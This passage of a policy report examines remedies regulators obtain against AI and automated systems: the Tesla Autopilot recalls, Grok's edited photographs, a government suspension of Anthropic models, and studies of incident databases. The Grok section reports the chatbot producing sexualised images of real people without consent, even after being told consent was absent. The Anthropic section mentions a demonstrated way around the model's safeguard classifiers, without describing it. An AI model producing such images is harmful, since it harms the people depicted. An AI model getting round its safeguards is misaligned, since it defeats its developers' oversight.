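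The larger recall, 23V-838, concerned Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that adapts to traffic. Drivers must watch the road the whole time they use it. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, which ended the original investigation, concluded that in some circumstances the controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

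Tesla filed the recall in December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars and had five parts, which the agency's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| A driver nudges the wheel, which turns off automatic steering but leaves cruise control on | An optional setting in which the nudge turns off both, so that the car slows noticeably |
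| Drivers can use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter checks on attention as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after starting Autopilot | Closer monitoring in those moments |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Warnings are too small | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

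These changes range from larger text, which is close to a disclosure remedy, to the suspension, which limits access. None of them directly changes how Autopilot steers or brakes while it is on. They are meant to change how the driver behaves, so their effect depends on how drivers respond, much as the effect of a chatbot's disclaimer depends on its users.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in April 2024, less than five months after the recall. It had already counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In nine of them the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and in six it lost grip on a slippery road. The other five happened after the driver accidentally nudged the wheel, a confusion the optional setting was meant to prevent.

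In NHTSA's own driving tests, testers could not identify any difference between the old and new software in how the sequence of warnings began when the camera that watches the driver was covered. The agency noted that the optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and that drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2024), doubted that much analysis had gone into showing that the changes would improve safety.

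Twenty crashes are not enough to show that the repair failed, because judging whether crashes had become rarer requires knowing how far the repaired cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the repair, and for any predictions Tesla had made of how many crashes each measure would prevent. As of early December 2026, no published conclusion of the inquiry is known.

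By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In a recall for faulty airbags, a rate that high would mean that nearly all the cars had been fixed. But this update was meant to keep drivers attentive, and the installation rate shows only that Tesla delivered the software, not whether drivers pay more attention.

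Removing rolling stops did not make Tesla's software comply with traffic laws in general. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas had reportedly broken traffic laws while using self-driving technology. The 2022 recall covered only one programmed manoeuvre, so Tesla could comply fully without changing anything else the car did.

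The main crash Condon covers shows why crash counts need care. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. A regulator that relied on drivers' accounts would have blamed the software.

There is a similar doubt about Waymo's driverless taxis. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into the company's repair for school bus violations. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had completed a software fix in November 2025, according to CBT News. The taxis have no driver to keep attentive, so the fix acted only on the driving software, and even that kind of remedy can fail.

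### Grok's edited photographs

In early January 2026, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images without the subjects' consent.

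X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but did not change the function itself. In mid-January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues. The company had made Grok's public account on X, which had attracted the complaints, more restrictive, but the separate chatbot still produced sexualised images in response to most of the reporters' requests, even when they said that the person had not consented.

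The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate such content gives European authorities a more direct basis for action than the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its investigation of Grok. An authority can test compliance by submitting a set of photographs and requests to the system. It doesn't need to see the model weights, but it must test every product that offers the function.

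### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government had two AI models taken off the market within days of their release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but with added *classifiers*, programs that recognise certain kinds of request. Anthropic used them to divert requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

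On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding.

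Anthropic objected that the problem was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The company then trained a new classifier to block that method. The government allowed access to return in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

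The directive only limited who could use the models, but it led Anthropic to change the software around them because the company wanted them back on sale. The new classifier affects which requests the model answers. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had also prompted changes, but not to the chatbot's answers.

It is hard to tell how much safer the product became. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders do not know what test, if any, the classifier had to pass. Blocking one known method is also much narrower than keeping all dangerous requests away from the model.

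The episode is a weak precedent for the same reason. An executive order signed a week before the directive expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, but it acted under a voluntary agreement and under protest. The next company to receive such a demand will have no published rule on what it must change before its model can return.

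### What the measured changes have in common

Only the housing settlement combined a binding figure with an independent test of the result. There is some evidence that behaviour also changed in the cases of rolling stops, Grok's public account and Fable 5, but it is mostly the company's own statement or a small test.

In all four cases, someone had identified an output or action that had to change. Meta had to alter the mix of people who saw an ad, and Tesla had to stop its cars from rolling through stop signs. The large Autopilot recall had a vaguer aim, to reduce misuse, and Tesla could install all five measures without anyone knowing how much misuse remained. Rite Aid's settlement also lacked a figure for the harm it was meant to prevent.

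The companies also had direct control over what they had to change. Meta could adjust a bid, see the effect on the audience and adjust it again while the ad was still running. Reducing false statements about people is harder for a developer because, while software can count impressions by itself, someone has to know what happened at the trial to recognise a false claim about Morell.

In the best-documented case, Meta remained under pressure after the announcement. It had to report every four months to a reviewer and a government department, and a court could enforce the figures. The strongest sign that this pressure mattered is how Meta treated job and credit ads, where it used the same system without those duties.

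The housing case also shows how literally a company may meet a target. Meta improved the proportions of impressions measured under the order, while the number of people who saw each ad, which was not measured, fell.

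## How often do cases end in notices, new terms or opt-outs?

Nobody appears to have counted how often AI enforcement cases end in notices, new terms or opt-outs. A limited search in early December 2026 found no dataset that sorts the cases by type of remedy. Official statistics count fines, while trackers and tallies of FTC cases sort them by topic, authority, date or amount of money.

The closest evidence comes from two studies of AI incidents, which are reported harms or near harms involving an AI system, whether or not any authority acts on them. In one study, regulators initiated a change to the system's design in fewer than 1% of incidents. In the other, an authority or court stopped the system in about 8%.

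### Official statistics and trackers

The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the corrective powers of Europe's data protection authorities, from warnings to bans, but its table of results covers only fines and has no separate figure for AI. The national figures add up to 2,161 fines in 2025, worth more than €1.1 billion.

Counting only fines can leave out other remedies. In November 2025 the Belgian authority fined the data broker Infobel €40,000 and ordered it to erase data that it had no valid legal basis for holding. This case appears in the table only as one of Belgium's four fines. Austria's authority ordered the removal of unnecessary tracking cookies in a case about Microsoft's software for schools. The EDPB mentions no fine in that case, so the case would not appear in the table.

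Researchers have had the same difficulty. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) relied on a law firm's online collection because the EU had no common database of national decisions. According to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), fines have attracted more empirical research than any other aspect of enforcement. The review mentions a study of 700 decisions and documents from six authorities, but that study was designed to develop a method for assessing effects on human rights.

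American sources are no more complete. An FTC list of its AI work (2025) includes several kinds of outcome, such as bans on training models with unlawfully obtained data and duties to substantiate claims, but not how often each occurred. Another FTC summary mentions "multiple actions requiring deletion of algorithmic work product" but gives no number. AI Analytics' *FTC press releases* covers about 11,000 announcements since 2016, but sorts them by keywords in their titles, such as "data privacy" or "settlement".

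Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counts at least 13 FTC actions since September 2024 and describes them all as deceptive marketing cases. The article appears to be machine-written, so the count needs checking before it can be relied on. The description also doesn't fit the case against Rytr, which had to give up a function.

Even an accurate count of marketing cases would not show what remedies they led to. Evolv, which sells weapons scanners, agreed in November 2024 to stop making unsupported claims about them. According to Everything-PR, the order also gave certain school customers 60 days to cancel their contracts. That right lets a school get rid of the scanners but does not change how they work or how they are advertised.

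Trackers of AI policy have a similar gap. Digital Policy Alert's *Canadian privacy authorities concluded joint investigation into OpenAI OpCo* (2026) records the policy area, type of authority and dates, but has no field for the remedy. Nobody could use such entries to count how many investigations ended in a privacy notice and how many in a filter.

### Responses to 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after AI incidents became public. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-maintained collection of AI incidents and controversies.

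The researchers drew up ten categories of response from 200 incidents that led to concrete action, such as a refund or a redesign. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, apply the categories to the whole collection and identify who initiated each response. The table shows seven of the ten categories, and an incident can appear in several rows.

| Response | Incidents | Share of all incidents | Share in which a regulator, court or other public body initiated it |
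|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | 0.3% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | 20.8% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | 1.9% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or ban | 114 | 11% | 9.5% |
| Change to the system's design or development | 112 | 11% | 0.8% |
| Change to a law or policy | 79 | 7% | 5.1% |
| Discontinued product or feature | 47 | 4% | 0.6% |

Companies initiated the design change in 109 of the 112 incidents that had one. The 0.8% figure for public bodies amounts to eight or nine incidents.

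The 51% in the first row covers statements that include apologies, excuses and denials, so it is not the share of cases that ended in disclosure. Most of these statements are nothing like a permanent warning under a chat window. Disclosure remedies are hard to find in the data. The Dutch privacy authority fined TikTok €750,000 for having no privacy notice in Dutch, and TikTok then added one. Xiao and colleagues put the new notice under changes to a law or policy, the same category as Taiwan's decision to make deepfakes a crime.

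The 0.8% probably understates the influence of authorities. A company that redesigns its product because a regulator is investigating it may still count as the initiator. Some changes to a system's behaviour also fall into other rows. Xiao and colleagues list a recall of about 50,000 Teslas, apparently the one over rolling stops, under recalls rather than design changes, although the fix was new software.

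A broader measure adds up the actions that public bodies initiated in the rows for design changes, removals and recalls, and discontinued products. The total is at most 3.3% of incidents, and it includes cases in which an authority only had a piece of content taken down.

### Stops in 1,213 incidents

Perez used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, another public collection, to study what, if anything, had stopped the system in each incident. Of the 1,400 incidents coded, Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

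In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an administrative authority or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off the system | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

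Authorities and courts therefore account for 99 stops. That is 41% of all stops but only 8% of the incidents.

A stop is different from a modification. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) separates *abandonment*, the decision to give up a system because of its harms, from *repair*, which improves a system and keeps it running. Similarly, Perez's coding does not count a later patch as a stop, or the withdrawal of a product after the harm is complete. On this test, the court order that changed Facebook's housing advertisements would not be a stop, because the advertisements kept running.

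The line between stopping a system and modifying it is not always clear. In 2020 an Italian court held that the delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders with a discriminatory algorithm and had to change it. Perez codes this case as a judicial stop, although the remedy could equally count as a modification.

Suppose an authority upheld Ida Morell's complaint about the false fraud conviction. Whether it ordered a filter on her name or only a disclaimer, the chatbot would keep running and Perez's data would show no stop. The 80% therefore includes incidents in which a company substantially changed its system as well as incidents in which it did nothing.

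### Why incidents are not enforcement cases

Most incidents never reach an authority, as far as the public record shows. In the collection used by Xiao and colleagues, public bodies investigated about one incident in five. Many incidents involve an individual misusing a tool whose maker may have broken no law.

Enforcement can also begin without an incident. Italy's competition authority acted against DeepSeek because the company's warnings were inadequate, and did not need to identify a user who had been harmed. Collections built from news reports may miss such cases.

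Some of the recent incidents in Perez's study may still lead to an order. Half of the incidents in the study date from 2024 or later, and the Canadian investigation of ChatGPT took three years.

A third, larger study has the same problem more severely. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from the two repositories already mentioned and from one run by the OECD. It represents each entry by a single news article, normally the first one linked to it. A first report will often appear long before a regulator decides anything.

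Their categories do not isolate remedies either. One groups regulators' investigations, orders and fines together, whatever the orders required. Another includes a response by OpenAI that changed how ChatGPT answers questions about personal problems and also added reminders to take breaks, which are closer to a notice.

Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that companies do much of their repair work privately. Retraining and engineering fixes seldom appear in the news, whereas lawsuits and regulatory orders usually do. All three studies may therefore miss changes to systems, including some made after pressure from an authority.

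### Errors by the language models that did the coding

Xiao and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo against human coders on 200 examples, 20 for each category. It was right on 87% of examples overall, but on only 16 of the 20 (80%) for design changes. With a sample that small, its true accuracy on design changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

The real share is higher than 11% if the model misses more design changes than it wrongly labels, and lower if the reverse is true. The number that public bodies initiated is especially sensitive to errors, since a few wrong labels could double it, but even ten times as many would be only 8% of incidents.

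Perez had two models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, code every incident independently. They agreed on what had stopped the system about 80% of the time. This figure overstates their reliability, because two coders that usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

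Perez settled the disagreements between the models using rules set in advance, then reviewed 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. Those 24 were chosen because they were difficult, so the error rate across the whole set should be lower. Deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share of cases in which the system kept running from 80% to about 86%. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable than any of the smaller figures.

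### The cases described above, by depth of remedy

The next table sorts 28 remedies from the preceding sections by the deepest layer each company had to change. It classifies each remedy by what the company had to do or committed to doing, whether or not the change worked. For instance, the FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica covered "any algorithms or equations" derived even partly from the Facebook data (quoted in Mintz, 2024), so it counts as destruction of a model even though the company had already collapsed.

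If an authority suspended a system and later let it return, the table shows what changed when it returned. A remedy counts as binding if an authority or court can enforce it, even if the company agreed to it. Brackets mark remedies that have ended.

| Deepest change | Binding | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, terms or advertising | Mistral AI; NOVA AI; Pieces; DoNotPay; Workado; ChatGPT, Italy, 2024 (annulled 2026) | – |
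| Opt-out | – | DeepSeek, South Korea |
| Training data | Grok's use of X posts, Ireland | ChatGPT, Canada; Meta's AI training, Brazil |
| Access or functions | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023; DeepSeek, Italy (privacy case); Replika; Tesla's rolling stops; Tesla's Autopilot; Rytr (set aside 2025) | – |
| Filter or other software around the model | Meta's housing advertisements (expired 2026) | Meta's AI training, Ireland; Grok's edited photographs; Claude Fable 5 |
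| Model weights, through further training | DeepSeek, Italy (consumer case) | – |
| Destruction of a model, product still on offer | WW; Ring | – |
| Destruction of a model, product already closed | Cambridge Analytica; Everalbum; Edmodo; Rite Aid; Avast | – |

The table leaves out pending lawsuits and the Italian fine on Character.AI's developer, which came with no known remedy. It also leaves out Waymo's school bus repair, because it is unclear which layer Waymo changed.

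Companies in the right-hand column may still have been responding to government action. Meta's plan in Brazil and the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 both followed a government suspension.

DeepSeek's consumer case is the hardest to classify. Its most visible result was a banner, but DeepSeek also made an enforceable promise to train the model further, so the rule puts the case in the row for model weights. Coding by measurable results would put it in the top row, because the promise has no target.

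The entries without brackets are not known to have ended, but some now apply to very little because the business has shrunk or closed, as with Rite Aid's stores. Other American orders could also end early, because the review that ended Rytr's order covers all the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### How far the choice of cases affects the count

In seven of the 28 cases (25%), the most far-reaching change was a notice, new terms or an opt-out. These are prominent cases, and several were included because their remedies changed the system itself, so the figure doesn't establish that most remedies go further than notices, terms or opt-outs.

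Leaving out the five examples of changed systems (Meta's housing advertisements, the two Tesla recalls, Grok's photographs and Claude Fable 5) raises the share to seven in 23. Also leaving out the five destroyed models whose products had already closed raises it to seven in 18. If DeepSeek's consumer case then moves to the top row, the share is eight in 18, or 44%. These shares are not estimates for AI enforcement as a whole.

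Counting only the deepest change in each remedy also understates how common disclosure is. At least 14 of the 28 remedies included some kind of notice, often alongside a more demanding measure, as in Meta's plan for Brazil.

Among the chatbot cases in the table, only DeepSeek's consumer commitments require a company to work on the model itself. Most of the binding remedies for chatbots concern wording or access, and the filters that Meta, xAI and Anthropic added were formally voluntary.

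### The strongest supportable claim

How often enforcement cases end in notices, new terms or opt-outs is unknown, but these are established outcomes in Italy, the United States and South Korea, and they occur under both privacy and consumer law. In the public record of AI incidents, authorities seldom initiate a change to a system's design. The best available figure is under 1%, and it would still be low if the coding had missed most such changes.

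## Why do authorities accept disclosure?

When an authority accuses a company of telling users too little, telling them more settles the matter, even if the authority has ample money and clear powers. Small budgets, missing evidence, doubtful powers and the risk of losing in court also play a part, but they seem to do so mostly earlier, by leading authorities to choose accusations that a warning can settle.

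### The accusation

AGCM accused both DeepSeek and Mistral of telling users too little about hallucinations. Only DeepSeek promised to work on its models, but AGCM closed both cases on nearly identical reasoning, accepting better information for users as enough.

American consumer law is similar. The usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, as the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued in joint comments to the FTC. They cite the Workado and DoNotPay orders as proper uses of the FTC's power.

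They were objecting to a policy statement, proposed by the FTC in July 2026, on developers that steer a chatbot's answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC considers this potentially deceptive because users expect objectivity and accuracy. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a developer may reduce its liability with a disclosure prominent enough to change those expectations. It could then go on steering the answers. The proposal is more lenient about hallucinations, since errors caused by technical limitations generally do not raise the same concerns. Sayyed (2026) criticises much of the proposal but supports telling consumers when a system pursues aims they would not expect.

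In this proposal, the preference for disclosure comes from the legal theory alone, since the FTC was not facing a trial or short of evidence against a particular company.

A deception case can still end with an order to destroy a model, as it did when the FTC found that Everalbum had misled people about their photos and used them to build face recognition models. Everalbum had obtained the photos through its false statements, so correcting the statements would have let it keep the benefit. Workado had gained customers through a false accuracy figure, and it could write to them to correct it.

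### The Georgetown diagnosis

*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from Georgetown University, examines why US federal agencies seldom change how technology companies behave. It mainly criticises consent orders. A typical FTC order requires a "comprehensive" privacy or data security programme, under which the company hires staff, monitors itself and pays for audits. Other orders add a privacy committee to the board or a chief privacy officer. The product that caused the harm can stay the same. If the company breaks the law again, the FTC usually imposes a relatively small fine and another order of the same kind, although it has obtained billions of dollars from Facebook and Amazon.

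A compliance programme resembles a disclaimer in that the company can add it without changing the product, but it is not a disclosure remedy, because users may never hear of it. The paper is therefore better evidence that remedies leave the product unchanged than that they consist of warnings.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that agencies too rarely use injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, to obtain a redesign. They suggest that officials may feel they lack the expertise to prescribe engineering details, or may fear that a judge will reject a specific demand or that politicians will punish them for it. They do not decide between these two explanations.

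Its main counterexample comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card with insufficient consumer protections, the bureau stopped the bank from launching new consumer credit cards. The second Trump administration has since largely dismantled the bureau.

### Money and settlement

According to Cohen and colleagues, understaffed agencies feel pressure to settle and to avoid complex cases. Their evidence is that agency heads from both parties regularly complain to Congress about resources. Few agency heads tell Congress that they have enough money, so this evidence is weak.

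Even if authorities do face financial pressure, it explains why they settle better than it explains what the settlements contain. The Justice Department and Meta settled the housing case within days of the lawsuit, yet that settlement led to numerical targets. The cost of supervision is a more plausible link between money and weak remedies, since a banner is much easier to check than an error rate. But authorities can shift that cost to the company, as when Meta had to pay for its own reviewer.

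Bargaining power also matters. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its main injunction power to seek restitution. A company facing the FTC for the first time may therefore risk little by refusing to redesign a profitable product. Giving up a model is easier when the product has already shut down, as it had in five of the seven deletion cases.

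### Evidence from inside the company

Cohen and colleagues use the term *epistemic gap* for agencies' inability to see how companies' systems work. The gap also weakens an agency in negotiations, because a company will concede more if the agency looks able to win at trial.

A case about missing warnings largely avoids this problem. AGCM could base its opening letters on the chat windows, terms and help pages that any user could open. A case about the errors themselves would probably have required evidence from inside the company. DeepSeek told AGCM that it has no offices outside China, which would make an inspection difficult.

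More access would not always help. OpenAI had never measured the general accuracy of answers about individuals for the models under investigation, so the Canadian regulators could not have found that figure in its files. An authority in that position has to order the measurement or do it itself before it can set a limit.

### Doubtful powers and the risk of reversal

The FTC can ask a court for an injunction. This power arguably covers orders to redesign a product, but Cohen and colleagues find "scant authority" for that reading. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, denies that the FTC's mandate lets it dictate the design of AI platforms.

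A 2018 court decision gives officials another reason for caution. The FTC had found that poor data security at LabMD, a medical laboratory, exposed the personal information of 9,300 people, and it ordered the company to adopt a reasonable security programme. A federal appeals court vacated the order. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court objected that the order prohibited nothing and told LabMD to overhaul its security to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* explains that if the FTC later accused LabMD of contempt, the two sides would have to argue about what was reasonable given the state of the industry at the time. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* warned that the ruling could affect many consent orders,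 including some unrelated to data security.

The court in LabMD objected to vagueness, so an official who has read the decision may well prefer to require a specific disclaimer under a chat window. But technical orders can also be precise. The numerical targets in Meta's housing order were far more definite than a duty to be reasonable. LabMD is therefore a bigger threat to the compliance programmes that Cohen and colleagues criticise than to a precise technical order.

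Doubts about legal powers explain less in Europe, where the GDPR expressly allows authorities to order specific changes. Even so, authorities have not used this power against a model's false statements about a named person in any published decision. Fear of reversal is easier to understand after the court in Rome annulled the Italian fine on OpenAI. But the annulled decision had ordered a publicity campaign and no change to the model, so a disclosure remedy can also be overturned on appeal. The commitments AGCM accepted are safer mainly because the companies proposed them and have little reason to appeal. A redesign proposed by a company would have the same advantage.

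### Limits on compelled speech

The US First Amendment restricts the government's power to control private speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The three groups extend this reasoning to developers' choices about how to train and instruct a model. They argue that if the FTC could make a company build its chatbot to match the agency's reading of the company's advertisements, a rule about truthful advertising would become a "design mandate over expressive output". TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, also argues that the FTC has not explained how the First Amendment could allow it to police such steering as deception.

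Factual notices have a better chance in court. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes seems to fit. The three groups argue that a statement that the developer puts ideology ahead of accuracy does not, because it would force the company to condemn its own values. The speech argument therefore rules out some disclosures as well as some redesigns.

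The decisions they rely on concern newspapers, search results, video games and social media feeds. It is uncertain how far courts will extend them to a chatbot's false statement about a private person. The First Amendment also does not bind Italian authorities, so it cannot explain AGCM's banners.

### Faults that can be reduced but not removed

If nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations, as AGCM accepted, a company ordered to stop them all would have to withdraw its chatbot. Any remedy short of withdrawal therefore needs to include a warning.

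This explains why a remedy includes a warning, but not why it lacks a limit on errors. Error rates vary widely, even among OpenAI's own models. The housing order dealt with a similar difficulty by letting a set share of ads exceed the limit. An authority could include a similar tolerance in an order about false answers if it had a test it trusted.

### The case for choosing disclosure

Some officials and scholars prefer disclosure, or at least prefer it to redesign, and they have good reasons. This report has so far described it as something authorities settle for.

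Disclosure is a quick remedy. Mistral offered its first commitments eight weeks after AGCM opened the case. AGCM closed the DeepSeek and Mistral cases in eight and a half months each, while the Canadian investigation of ChatGPT took three years. A dispute over acceptable error rates could easily have left Italian users without a usable warning for another year or two.

A warning can also remain in place after a company replaces its model. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the time the Canadian regulators reported, so an order to retrain either would have come too late. DeepSeek's banner will also apply to the next model the company uses in its chatbot.

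Officials can easily correct a mistake in a warning, but if they choose the wrong engineering fix, they may make a product worse for everybody. Even under Meta's carefully negotiated system, ads reached fewer people for the same money.

Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, defended restraint at a conference in March 2026. He said people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He added that the FTC was not coming from outside and "telling everyone how to run their business". He kept all options open but wanted a remedy to "actually solve the problem" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

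Disclosure also leaves the decision with users, who want different things from a chatbot. The three groups note that developers already compete on these differences. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be safe and accurate. To help people choose, the groups propose that developers publish facts such as the sources of their training data and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Users would learn more from these facts than from a general warning.

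Some opponents of heavy regulation also doubt that warnings work. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans and content restrictions, but advises policymakers not to rely on warning labels to teach users about harms.

The argument from choice is also weak when the person at risk is not the user, as with the bookkeeper Ida Morell. For harmful products more generally, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) concludes from litigation over tobacco, pharmaceuticals and e-cigarettes that lasting change typically requires both damages and court-ordered changes in a company's behaviour.

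### What a richer and stronger agency would do

Tight budgets, limited knowledge of companies' systems and doubtful powers to order redesigns push agencies towards disclaimers. Without these constraints, an agency would still accept a disclaimer if it had alleged only that users lacked information. It would probably also want one for any fault that engineers could not remove, alongside a limit on how often the fault occurred. In the United States, it would also have to respect the First Amendment.

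NHTSA has legal powers similar to this agency's, since it can order a car maker to remedy a defect. But in the large Autopilot recall, NHTSA had identified the problem as insufficient controls and warnings, and Tesla's remedy matched that description.

DeepSeek's treatment in Italy points the same way. Two months before AGCM opened its case about warnings, the privacy authority limited the company's use of Italians' data with immediate effect. It acted urgently, before finishing its investigation, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The two cases involved the same company in the same country but different violations. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek also responded differently, denying that European privacy law applied to it but negotiating with AGCM.

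The FTC's record shows that remedies also depend on the preferences of the people in charge. Hughes and Whitford note that privacy settlements commonly included orders to delete data and algorithms under Lina Khan, who led the agency until January 2025. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive uses of data. The settlement prohibits them from misrepresenting their practices but doesn't require them to delete or pay anything. The facts of the cases differ, but the FTC brought both kinds of case under the same prohibition on deception. More money or a clearer statute would not be enough to make officials who share Meador's view order a redesign.

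## Do disclaimers change what users and companies do?

General warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes have had weak and inconsistent effects in experiments. Warnings that a specific piece of content is false work better, but they do not fully remove its influence. There is less evidence on companies. Few employers visibly complied with a New York City law requiring them to publish audits of hiring software, and a court in Georgia counted OpenAI's disclaimers in the company's favour when it dismissed a defamation suit.

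### From a warning to a different decision

A disclaimer can help only by changing what the reader does. The banner under DeepSeek's false answer about Ida Morell helps her only if the building firm owner in Bolzano notices it, understands that the chatbot may have invented the answer, doubts this answer in particular, checks it, and acts on what he finds. Some users drop out at each step. If four in five of the users who reach each step complete it, about a third will complete all five.

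*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies using a similar chain of steps: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. It is therefore easier to tell from this research that a warning failed than at which step it failed.

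### Noticing and understanding

The evidence on whether users notice disclaimers is poor. For *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about money, health and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement made no statistically significant difference.

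The lowest figure, 3.12, came from texts with no disclaimer. People reported a moderate influence from a warning they had not seen, so these ratings are poor evidence of what anyone noticed. The survey is too weak to show whether Italy's competition authority was right to care about how DeepSeek's banner looked.

Some evidence supports the authority's premise that not everyone knows about hallucinations. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, some participants had not heard of them and apparently lost trust in chatbots when the survey showed them an example. But 49% of participants said their experience of hallucinations had left their trust unchanged. Some of these people may already have been suitably wary, and they would learn little from a banner.

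### Less trust in AI, same belief in the article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They divided 603 American adults into six groups of about 100. One group read a harmless article about a radio host, and the others read the misleading one with different bylines and notices.

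After reading the article, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the economy and how much they trusted AI-generated information. The disclaimer, shown after the article, had no significant effect on either. A longer, 174-word warning, shown before the article, explained why AI systems produce biased or invented claims. It lowered trust in AI-generated information, but the article persuaded these readers as much as those who had received no warning.

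Those readers had become more sceptical in general, but not of the text in front of them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The owner in Bolzano, who knows nothing of Morell's past, has the same problem.

A second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction. After reading an article full of invented experts and statistics, some participants were told that fact-checkers had found arguments in it misleading, and were given the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The general warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two was not significant either. With both together, the article had no detectable influence.

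The correction is hard to turn into a remedy for hallucinations, because a developer that knew an answer was false could fix the answer instead.

### An experiment in which a disclaimer helped

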